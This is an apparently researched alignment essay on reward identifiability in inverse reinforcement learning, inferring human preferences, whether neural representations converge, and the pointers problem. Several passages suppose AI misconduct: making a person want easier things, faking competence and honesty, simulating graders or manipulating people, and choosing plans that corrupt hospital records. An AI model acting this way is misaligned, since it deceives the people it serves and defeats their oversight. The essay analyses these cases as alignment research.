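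Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what remains unknown for an agent that plans ahead and makes errors like Nadia's. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in situation s, and let λ be the amount of noise. Let γ be the discount factor, which says how much a reward one step later counts relative to the same reward now. Then for any function v, the reward

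f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces the policy π, where s′ is the next situation. The function v gives the agent's prospects in each situation, and the policy puts no restriction on it. With 10 situations and 3 actions, a reward consists of 30 numbers. The policy supplies only 20, since the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. The other 10 are the values of v.

A student usually studies the night before a test. He may enjoy studying, which is worth 9 points to him that evening. Or he may get nothing from studying itself but value being prepared the next day at 10 points, each of which counts for 0.9 of a point that evening. Either way, studying is 9 points better than not studying, so he studies equally often, and we can't tell from his behaviour which explanation is right.

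Shifting reward in this way between an outcome and the action that leads to it is an example of potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to such shifts, and that econometricians and machine-learning researchers add a normalisation to get a unique answer. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, where behaviour also doesn't constrain rewards for events that never happen.

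### Changing the test

Cancelling the test would show why the student studies. Studying would still be worth 9 points to him if he enjoys it, but nothing if he only wants to be prepared. Watching a less patient student with the same rewards would also help. If a point tomorrow is worth only half a point today to that student, studying is worth 9 points if he enjoys it and 5 if he wants to be prepared.

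Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for two and for three experts. For cases where researchers can choose the environments, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a method in which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

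In practice, the environments or discount factors must also differ enough. Suppose researchers can measure the advantage of studying to within 0.1 points for each of the two students. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their estimate of what being prepared is worth could be off by 0.5 points. With 0.90 and 0.89, it could be off by 20 points, which is twice the true value.

Researchers also have to know the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found a reward that reproduced both experts' policies for every pair of discount factors tested. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

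The person's beliefs cause a similar problem, since a student who doesn't study may not know about the test. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour can't identify rewards, beliefs and discounting together without further restrictions. It describes a study of professional tennis players that assumed the server wants only to win the game. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer how each server thought different serves affected the chance of winning.

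A reward learned in one environment can also be badly wrong in another. Suppose someone always buys a raffle ticket that wins half the time. Winning might be worth 10 points to them and losing 0, or the reverse. Both rewards average 5 points, so they lead to the same behaviour. But if tickets won 90% of the time, a ticket would be worth 9 points under one reward and 1 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently. Their proof lets the reward depend on how an action turns out. The problem disappears for rewards that depend only on the situation and the action.

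### Only the equivalence class is redundant

Either half of a long record of the student's evenings is enough to work out his policy, and the policy determines the set of rewards that would produce it. This equivalence class of rewards can therefore be recovered from either half, which makes it a redund. It also mediates between the halves, because it determines the policy, and once the policy is known, neither half helps to predict the other. So the class is a natural latent over his behaviour.

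The student's actual reward can't be recovered from either half of the observed evenings. If the two explanations for his studying are equally likely, each half leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true, however many evenings it covers. As with the factors behind a questionnaire, an AI can explain everything the student does and still lack the latent variable that a psychologist has in mind.

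Including evenings without a test makes the reward redundant only if both halves contain some. If one half contains only evenings before tests, you still can't tell from that half whether he enjoys studying.

An AI that only has to act well in the same environment can usually use any reward in the class, as Skalse and colleagues show. When the data can't determine the exact reward, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) deliberately aims only for one under which the other players' best responses are approximately the same as under the true reward. But an AI that advises the student on whether to take a course with no tests needs to know more than the class.

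### Preferences and mistakes

All these results assume that researchers know how the person turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward R and a planner p that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

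Suppose Nadia leaves home late and misses a flight. The natural explanation is that she wanted to catch it and misjudged the traffic. But the following pairs also fit everything she does:

- She has no preferences, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward is.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, including miss the flight, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst action available.
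- Her preferences are the exact opposite of the natural ones, and her planner pursues the opposite of any reward it receives.

Observing Nadia in more environments can't rule these pairs out, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what she would do in every situation. They argue that choosing the simplest pair fails too. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every pair that fits produces Nadia's policy when the planner is applied to the reward, so none can be much simpler than her policy. The first three pairs in the list need only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. The fourth is about as complex as the natural pair, because reversing both parts takes very little code.

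The natural pair is probably more complex than the first three. It has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but do not prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair. The rest of the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the natural pair the shortest description.

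One reply is that the same argument would count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and a program of about the same length could put the whole history into the "laws". *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* suggests that this matters less in physics, because a physicist can use either of two theories that make identical predictions. The division does matter for an AI acting on Nadia's behalf, because under one pair it should help her catch the next flight and under another it should make sure she misses it.

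A better reply is that a weak assumption might be enough. If people get what they want more often than they would by chance, Nadia's preferences can't be the opposite of the natural ones. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this approach in principle. They call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must already share some, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. But the weak assumption doesn't exclude the pair in which Nadia plans perfectly and wanted to miss the flight. Excluding that pair requires a view about what counts as a mistake.

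A model of Nadia's brain gives an AI more evidence than her policy alone. The AI might find that one process represented the departure time while another underestimated the traffic. If it could infer from either her brain activity or her behaviour alone that she was aiming for the flight, that aim would be redundant over the two. But somebody would still have to decide which processes count as aims and which as errors, and the brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

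### Thirty-nine measures of risk-taking

Psychologists and economists have measured risk preference in many ways, which makes it a good test of whether real people have stable preferences that different observables reveal. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of it to 1,507 adults. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitudes, such as whether someone is generally a risk-taking person. Eight asked about actual activities, such as smoking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. A subgroup of 109 people repeated all the measures six months later.

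Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined long-running surveys covering 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Their reliability figure is the share of differences between people that isn't due to random error.

| Kind of measure | Agreement with others of its kind, Frey | Correlation after six months, Frey | Agreement with others of its kind, Bagaïni | Reliability, Bagaïni |
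|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reported activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Frey and colleagues found a general factor that explained about 19% of the variance across all 39 measures. Scores on this factor taken six months apart correlated at 0.85. The factor helped to explain the activities people reported, but little or nothing in the behavioural tasks. The average correlation between a task and a self-report was 0.06. Ranking people by their average performance on the tasks gave almost the same result as ranking them at random.

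Grouping helps with self-reports, as it did with Nadia's choices. If every pair of self-reports correlated at 0.20, two groups of 11 would correlate at 0.73. Behavioural tasks that correlate at 0.08 would have to be in groups of 32 to reach the same correlation.

Noise in the tasks doesn't seem to be the main reason for the poor agreement. Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. Agreement depended far more on whether two measures were of the same kind and whether they concerned the same area of life. Measures of different kinds had an average correlation of about 0.1 or less.

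The self-reports might agree with each other only because they all reflect how people see themselves. Frey and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. They cite research on impulsivity in which self-reports correlated at about 0.5 with what other people said about the person, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. The other people may have been influenced by the person's self-image, but they had also seen how the person behaved.

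### Preferences made on the spot

Some psychologists think people often have no ready-made preference to report, so they construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. In an experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

Suppose researchers repeatedly ask people what an hour of their time is worth. Half of the variance between people's answers is stable, and half comes from cues that change daily. Two long batches of answers from the same day would agree almost perfectly, but partly because they share that day's cues. Averages from two different days would have a correlation of 0.5, or 0.21 bits of shared information if the answers follow a bell curve. Averages over two separate sets of ten days would have a correlation of 0.91 and share 1.26 bits. If people made up their whole answer anew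 each day, averaging over more days would not raise the correlation.

The behavioural tasks lie between these cases. Frey and colleagues' participants behaved somewhat consistently on the same task six months apart, but hardly at all consistently from one task to another. That suggests several stable latents, each specific to a task or a few similar ones, rather than a single "willingness to take risks". Consistent with this, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found that working memory and numeracy had small positive correlations with self-reported risk tolerance, but on average none with risk-taking in behavioural tasks, where the results varied widely. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that links between risk-taking and brain activity also depend on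 the measure, so a more detailed model of the person may not contain a single risk preference either.

The way a person constructs preferences may stay the same even when the preferences themselves change. If Nadia always names a high price for an hour of her time when someone mentions dinner with her children, and a low one when someone mentions her rent, an AI can learn both responses. Each response would be redundant over occasions of its own kind. But the AI needs one price to decide whether to buy her a train ticket, and her responses don't determine which one she would stand by.

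### What a person would endorse

The preferences easiest to infer from behaviour may be ones the person rejects. In Bagaïni and colleagues' data, smoking had the highest reliability of the reported activities, at 0.91. Many smokers want to stop, but an AI that took the most redundant latent in their behaviour as their preference would keep buying them cigarettes.

Behaviour gives some evidence of what people endorse. A smoker who throws away a full packet, or asks a friend to hide it, seems to be acting on a wish to stop. But the same smoker may buy another packet the next day, and deciding which action was the mistake requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

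One could instead define the preference as what the smoker would say after careful reflection. The observables would then be the smoker's conclusions after separate discussions, and the preference would be redundant if every discussion led to the same conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence suggesting that the conclusions might often differ. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Other research found that the order of questions affects how people judge their own values. If two discussions led to opposite conclusions in 10% of cases, and both conclusions were equally common overall, knowing the conclusion of one discussion would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the conclusion of the other.

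Most such discussions never take place, so an AI would have to predict their outcome. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that people care about far more than they can ever show in their actions, and that an AI should infer some of a person's values from their other values. For example, a parent who cares about her children's education has a reason to care about the local library, even if she has never done anything for it. The inference relies on her values fitting together rationally, which is an assumption about how she plans. That assumption is hard to apply to a smoker who wants both to quit and to have a cigarette.

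## Whether trained models converge on the same representations

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called an embedding or representation. The network usually gives similar inputs similar numbers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one representation, which models the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

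Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that modern networks largely arrive at the same internal concepts. They also note that engineers have succeeded in attaching part of one network to another. Later studies support a narrower claim, partly because whether two networks' representations count as the same depends on how one measures similarity.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two networks' embeddings, researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network positions them relative to one another. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because the networks may use different numbers of dimensions and arrange them differently. Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they listed the ten inputs with the closest embeddings in each network and calculated the fraction that appeared on both lists. The score is the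 average of these fractions. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures and the language model the pictures' captions.

Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations. With pictures and captions from Wikipedia, better language models also agreed more with vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, so on average the lists shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Unrelated embeddings of 1,024 inputs would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real disagreement.

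They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world of separate events, where a picture and a caption each identify the event exactly. A network that learns which observations occur close together in time can end up with embeddings whose similarity, apart from a constant, is the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a,b) = log₂ [P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))]

If two events each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%, their pointwise mutual information is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The value is the same whether the events are represented by pictures or captions, because relabelling events doesn't change their probabilities.

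In this imaginary world, the event is an exact natural latent over the picture and the caption, because either one determines the event and they share no other information once it is known. The argument therefore assumes redundancy. Real captions leave out information, and Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their tests, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, which is consistent with missing information limiting that agreement.

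### Correcting for chance

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of inputs, however far apart. Each network supplies a table of similarities between inputs. After centring the tables, which removes the effect of each network's average embedding, one computes

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where K and L are the two tables. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional.

CKA gives large networks inflated scores. In its simplest form, the numerator is a sum of squared covariances between the dimensions of the two embeddings, so accidental covariances can't cancel out. If both embeddings are pure noise with d dimensions and n inputs, the score is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,096. The effect is smaller for real embeddings, which vary mostly along fewer directions. The chance level for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n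 − 1) for k neighbours, regardless of the number of dimensions.

Depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so they are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both. They shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and repeated the whole comparison each time, including the choice of the best layers. They then rescaled the real score so that 0 meant the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If that level is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

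Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they are converging on the overall arrangement of inputs.

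*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into a single tree, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. All 204 pairs of networks shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more.

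They then required the distances along shared links to match as well. At one setting, a 10% mismatch reduced a link's weight to 0.39, and average agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At a setting ten times stricter, about 6% of the original agreement remained for each. The advantage of larger models faded as the requirement tightened.

The result about distances is convincing because it holds for both measures. The evidence for global convergence is weaker, because the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. The two measures' rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs is therefore unsurprising.

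### Translating without a dictionary

Another approach is to try to convert one network's embeddings into another's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator on a million text embeddings from each of two models, with no passage embedded by both. They trained it to produce vectors that another network couldn't distinguish from the target model's real embeddings, to recover the original embedding after translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

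They tested it by translating a new text's embedding and checking whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target model belonged to the same text. The table gives the share of correct matches for some pairs of models. GTE, Stella and E5 all build on BERT, an earlier language model, while Granite and GTR build on others.

| Translation | Wikipedia text, no translation | Wikipedia text, translated | Medical records, translated |
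|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |

The last two rows are the most informative because those embeddings didn't match at all before translation. Models with a common ancestor often matched without translation, so their agreement is weak evidence of convergence. The translator was trained on Wikipedia text and often did much worse on medical records. It also did poorly with CLIP, a model trained on both images and text. The best of the five translations into CLIP's embeddings was right 35% of the time, and two were right 1% of the time or less.

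Learned translation has its own bias, because the result depends on how well the translator trains. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained each translator several times and kept the best. A translation may therefore fail because the translator didn't learn, even when the embeddings contain the needed information. For example, a translator trained on only 10,000 GTE embeddings was right 1% of the time when translating into GTR, compared with 81% for one trained on 50,000.

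### A proof for linear networks

Convergence might also come from the training method. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. One layer can stretch a feature and the next can shrink it back, which changes the representation between them but not the output. Infinitely many networks therefore fit the data equally well, and almost all of them have different internal geometry.

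The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights after each small random batch of data. It behaves roughly as if it also penalised large gradients, which measure how strongly the error responds to each weight. If a layer stretches a feature by a factor s, the relevant part of the penalty is

G₁/s² + G₂s²

where G₁ and G₂ are the average squared gradients for that feature's weights in this layer and the next. If G₁ is 16 and G₂ is 1, the penalty is 17 without stretching and falls to its minimum of 8 when s is 2. Training therefore has a reason to prefer one solution among the many that fit.

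Ziyin and Chuang prove that when two networks minimize the combined error and penalty, every layer of one matches every layer of the other up to rotation and scale. The networks can differ in width and depth, and each can receive its own invertible transformation of the same inputs.

They also list six ways to break the alignment:

- a penalty on large weights, called weight decay
- training in infinitely small steps without random batches, which preserves differences between the networks' starting weights
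- transforming the labels that one network learns to predict
- getting stuck at a solution that isn't the best one
- extra features in one network's data that the other's lacks
- a best solution so sharply curved that ordinary training steps can't settle there

Weight decay is common, and real networks aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't explain the partial agreement that Huh and colleagues measured. But it shows that networks can agree because they share a training method. The proof doesn't rely on any of the three causes that Huh and colleagues suggested: greater capacity, a wider range of tasks and a bias towards simple solutions.

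### Shared data and human text

Networks also share much of their training data. Ziyin and Chuang cite earlier work in which models trained on completely unrelated data showed no alignment. This could happen even if networks converge on reality, since unrelated data may describe different parts of it, but it would also be expected if networks align only because they absorb the same statistics. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want AI to resemble human intelligence and that current hardware favours certain designs. They also doubt that specialised systems, such as one that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, would have much in common.

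Some philosophers object to inferring a shared picture of reality from similar embeddings. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts a general claim that embeddings align but calls the Platonic version unmotivated, arguing that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two networks with this state would look perfectly aligned under either reading.

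For the same reason, agreement among AIs doesn't establish agreement with people. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, two networks might both sort the pictures by background. Huh and colleagues review some evidence that compares models with people directly. Language models arrange colours much as people perceive them, and so does a method that uses only which colours appear together in photographs. Vision models' measures of similarity also resemble people's judgements, even without training to imitate them.

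*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a further test. If scale and ability push models towards a representation of reality that brains share, larger and more capable models should also match recorded brain activity more closely. A positive result would still have a rival explanation, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

That text may itself carry human concepts. You can tell that there is a dog from either a photograph of one or the caption "a dog in the snow", so "dog" is roughly redundant over the two, whether or not it would be redundant over measurements of the animal alone. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, had representations more similar to those of language models than other vision models did, and the similarity fell after further training to classify images. This is encouraging for finding human concepts in today's models, but it is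 weaker evidence about an AI that learns mainly from its own sensors.

### Why similar geometry isn't enough

Neither shared neighbours nor CKA measures mediation or redundancy. If two networks each received Maya's note and represented its three coin flips identically, both similarity scores would be perfect, even though her whole note isn't a redund.

Two natural latents can also be isomorphic but have different geometry. One network might place the four values of (A,B) at the corners of a square, while another places them along a line at position 2A + B. The values (0,1) and (1,0) are at opposite corners of the square but next to each other on the line. The weak agreement on distances that You et al. found is therefore not evidence against natural latents.

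A score can also stay high when a concept that matters is lost. If an embedding has 100 independent features that vary equally, removing one, such as whether the diamond in the vault is real, reduces the average squared distance between inputs by only 1%.

Learned translation is closer to the subject of Theorem 1, because it tests whether one network's embedding can be computed from another's. But it treats the embedding as a whole, and a correct match among 8,192 texts doesn't show that the translation preserved every small distinction.

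### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would start with two observables, such as the left and right halves of a photograph, and a candidate latent R, such as whether the photograph shows a dog. In this example, half of the photographs show one. Researchers could take R from people's labels or look for it among the features of a first network. They would then run a second network on the same photographs and call its internal state Λ. R, Λ and the photographs would have a joint distribution, so the networks wouldn't need to assign probabilities to images, which many vision models can't do.

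The first step is to estimate the redundancy errors by training one classifier to predict R from the left half and another to predict it from the right. Apart from sampling error, a classifier's average log loss on new photographs is at least the remaining entropy of R given that half, so the estimate is unlikely to be too low. If each classifier is right 98% of the time and reports its confidence accurately, each error is about 0.14 bits.

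Researchers would next estimate Λ's mediation error, which is how much the left half still helps to predict the right half once Λ is known. If this is 0.05 bits, Theorem 1 limits the missing information about R to 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.05, or 0.33 bits. Finally, they would train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read R from Λ. A log loss of 0.25 bits would be within the bound.

A loss of 0.6 bits would mean that the probe was too weak or that one of the estimates was wrong, not that the theorem was false. Researchers would learn from such a test whether the errors for real concepts and real networks are small enough to make the bound useful.

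Mediation is likely to be the main obstacle. The two halves of a photograph share a lot of detail, such as the exact height where a branch crosses the middle. If Λ leaves even 1 bit of this shared detail unexplained, the bound exceeds 1 bit and guarantees nothing about a yes-or-no concept. The error is also hard to estimate, because it is the difference between two uncertainties, and a weak predictor can distort either one.

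One remedy is to replace each half with a short summary, such as twenty yes-or-no features. This can't increase the mediation error, but R must still be readable from each summary. If researchers shrink each summary to just a guess about the dog, the mediation test adds little to the probe.

Λ can also contain too much detail. If it has enough to reconstruct the whole photograph, it mediates and determines R, but the internal state of a network with random weights might do the same. Researchers would therefore need to test narrower parts of the trained network and compare the results with those from an untrained one.

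Testing uniqueness as well would require measuring R's own mediation error, looking for a natural latent separately in the second network, and checking that each latent nearly determines the other. It would help if the two networks had different designs and shared no training data. A network trained on uncaptioned camera images from a wandering robot would make a better second network than another one trained on the web.

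## Whether recoverable latents solve the pointers problem

Even if researchers ran such tests and found that an AI's internal state contained nearly all the information in a person's concepts, they would still have to get the AI to act on the things those concepts refer to. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) introduces this difficulty with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, there is a genocide in a remote country. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include mass graves, mostly in news reports, and doesn't notice the killing in the others. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news.

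People care about whether others are dying, not just about their own estimate of it. Someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out. Wentworth therefore describes values as a function of the true state of the latents in a person's model. More detailed data wouldn't solve the pointers problem, because people care about trees and other people rather than molecules.

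An AI that plans with the person's model inherits the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the latents the person values. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the AI can't make them happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy isn't what the person wanted.

### Related problems

Several other difficulties are also called the pointers problem. One is that nobody can inspect a whole world, so people judge plans by summaries. An AI that searches for plans with attractive summaries will tend to find plans whose faults the summaries leave out.

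Another problem arises when engineers give the AI a short goal, such as "help this person get what they want", instead of a full description of the person's values. The AI could then achieve its goal by making the person want things that are easier to get. Inferring values from behaviour is another of these problems.

A mismatch between models matters even when the person doesn't believe in something unreal, such as ghosts. For example, an AI that uses the network theory of depression may understand the illness better than a person who thinks of it as one hidden condition, but "cure my depression" has no obvious translation into the AI's terms.

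In one proposed remedy, the person asks whether the AI's judgements track depression better than their own and, if so, trusts them as they might trust an experienced psychiatrist's. This would let the AI use its better model without a translation. But the person would be relying on evidence of the AI's competence and honesty, which a capable AI might be able to fake.

In a harder version of the ghost example, someone's reasons for being honest and diligent all involve pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might not trust their first reaction and want time to work out what to value instead. An AI could predict that first reaction perfectly and still not know whether the person would endorse it.

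### Whether the AI has a counterpart

Wentworth and Lorell set out to guarantee that translation is possible. A full solution to the pointers problem needs more than that.

| What a solution requires | What the natural latent theorems provide |
|---|---|
| The AI's model contains the person's concept | A guarantee, if the concept is redundant, the AI's latents mediate and both models agree on the observables |
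| Engineers can find the concept and compute it | Conditions for checking a candidate, but no limit on the cost of finding one |
| Engineers know which latent the person means | Uniqueness, for one chosen set of observables |
| The AI acts on the latent and not on evidence for it | Nothing |
| The AI weighs latents as the person does | A limit on the information lost when several latents are combined |

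Even when the guarantee in the first row holds, the result can be unwelcome. Suppose two sisters sleep at opposite ends of a house, and on some nights both report hearing their grandmother's ghost walking. An AI predicts the same reports from a loose shutter that bangs in the wind. "The ghost walked last night" is redundant over the two reports, so the AI's latents must determine it, which they do through the shutter. If the sisters ask the AI to give their grandmother peace, it could nail the shutter down, which would stop the footsteps but wouldn't be what they meant.

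Critics of the natural abstraction programme object that redundancy depends on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always a fixed distance apart and on the same side, either left or right. Their positions share 1 bit, and the side they are on is a natural latent. But a physicist could equally well describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them. The distance never changes, so it shares no information with the centre of mass, and an AI that only had to explain these two variables wouldn't need a latent for the side.

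Wentworth again appeals to locality, but the critics reply that centre of mass is a reasonable description too. Locality also helps less with concepts such as "company", where people have already summarised the evidence in documents and accounts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has a different reason for doubt. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth guesses that they disagree mostly about whether an AI will share human concepts. He writes that if it won't, a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable, and he gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that it won't.

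Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was narrower than Wentworth's guess. He expects some match for purely predictive concepts, such as electrons, less for concepts tied to actions, and the least for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, "easy to understand" depends on effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort.

He thinks human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Others in the discussion pointed out that many human values concern people's own experiences, such as happiness and pain, or control over their own futures. "Apple", "gluon" and even "marriage" were given there as examples of concepts that aren't reflective.

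A concept can depend on human internals and still be redundant over what people do. Suppose half of a set of texts are easy for people to understand, and that we can tell whether a text is easy with 95% accuracy from either a reader's speed or their quiz score. Each measure then leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether a text is easy. An AI whose latents mediate between speed and score can lack at most 0.57 of the 1 bit of information about whether a text is easy, even if the AI itself finds every text easy. More reliable measures would tighten this bound.

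One commenter similarly expected an AI that predicts people to represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. But this gives no reason to expect the AI to share those goals.

Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half later, in the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though he wasn't confident. But he found it obvious that an AI wouldn't use the concept in its own thinking the way a person does. On that view, an AI is more likely to use a reflective concept differently from humans than to be unable to represent it.

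### Finding the counterpart

The critics also object that information theory doesn't account for how a mind encodes its concepts, and Wentworth has accepted this. A function that recovers a concept may take too much computation to run, as with encrypted text. It may also be too long to write down, in which case engineers would have to specify it very precisely.

In the same discussion, Wentworth described an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its latents determine everything about a company, including whether it is making a profit. But to give the AI an instruction about the company, someone would have to specify "company" in terms of quantum fields.

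A commenter replied that such an AI could adopt human concepts whenever it needed them, just as a physicist can solve a mechanics problem without relativity. Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, said the AI wouldn't have to adopt them. To answer an exam question, it could simulate the grader and choose the answer the grader would mark correct. To influence people, it could simulate how they would respond to different sounds from its speaker. An AI can therefore talk sensibly about companies, and even manipulate the people who run them, without using the concept of a company in its planning.

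The commenter also suggested defining the word by asking the AI whether a human would count something as "the company". This works well for ordinary cases, but it gives the wrong answer whenever a person would be fooled, as the human simulator does in the diamond example.

Another commenter argued that researchers had already used sparse autoencoders to find human-like concepts inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. The GPT-4 paper's first author disagreed, saying that features which look interpretable often have no simple description that predicts when they are active. Even with 16 million features, the autoencoder kept only enough information for GPT-4 to perform like a model trained with 10% of the computing power. This is weak evidence that the remaining concepts are alien, since the method might have missed them, but it shows that finding concepts in a real model was still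 difficult in 2024.

Engineers also have to decide when latents found in different places are the same concept. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. One possible answer is that the same rule for reading colour gives a natural latent over the parts of each object. That would explain why the two are the same concept, but an AI couldn't learn from it that "red hair" is usually orange.

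### Acting on the latent

Yudkowsky guessed that a separate concern was the larger source of disagreement. Even if a short translation of a human concept exists, he doubts that machine learning can reliably aim an AI at it, or at anything else its builders choose. Wentworth replied that they probably agreed about this. He doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either, but places some hope in finding an AI's internal search process and redirecting it towards a chosen concept.

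A more recent argument for optimism is that language models learn from so much human writing that human-like concepts are at least available to shape their motives. Critics often compare training to natural selection, but natural selection didn't involve learning from human writing. However, that writing also contains concepts such as "what a reader would approve of", so availability alone doesn't determine which concept training will select.

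An AI that acts on a nearly correct latent may still do badly. Suppose an AI manages a hospital for a person who values patients' health, but the AI acts on what the records show. For all but one in a million possible plans, the records correctly show whether patients are getting better. The other plans corrupt the records, which then give no information about the patients and leave 1 bit of uncertainty.

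The average uncertainty is one millionth of a bit if the AI can tell which plans are exceptional, and about a hundred-thousandth of a bit if it can't. By any average measure, health and the records are almost perfectly isomorphic. Researchers sampling plans at random would need about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exception.

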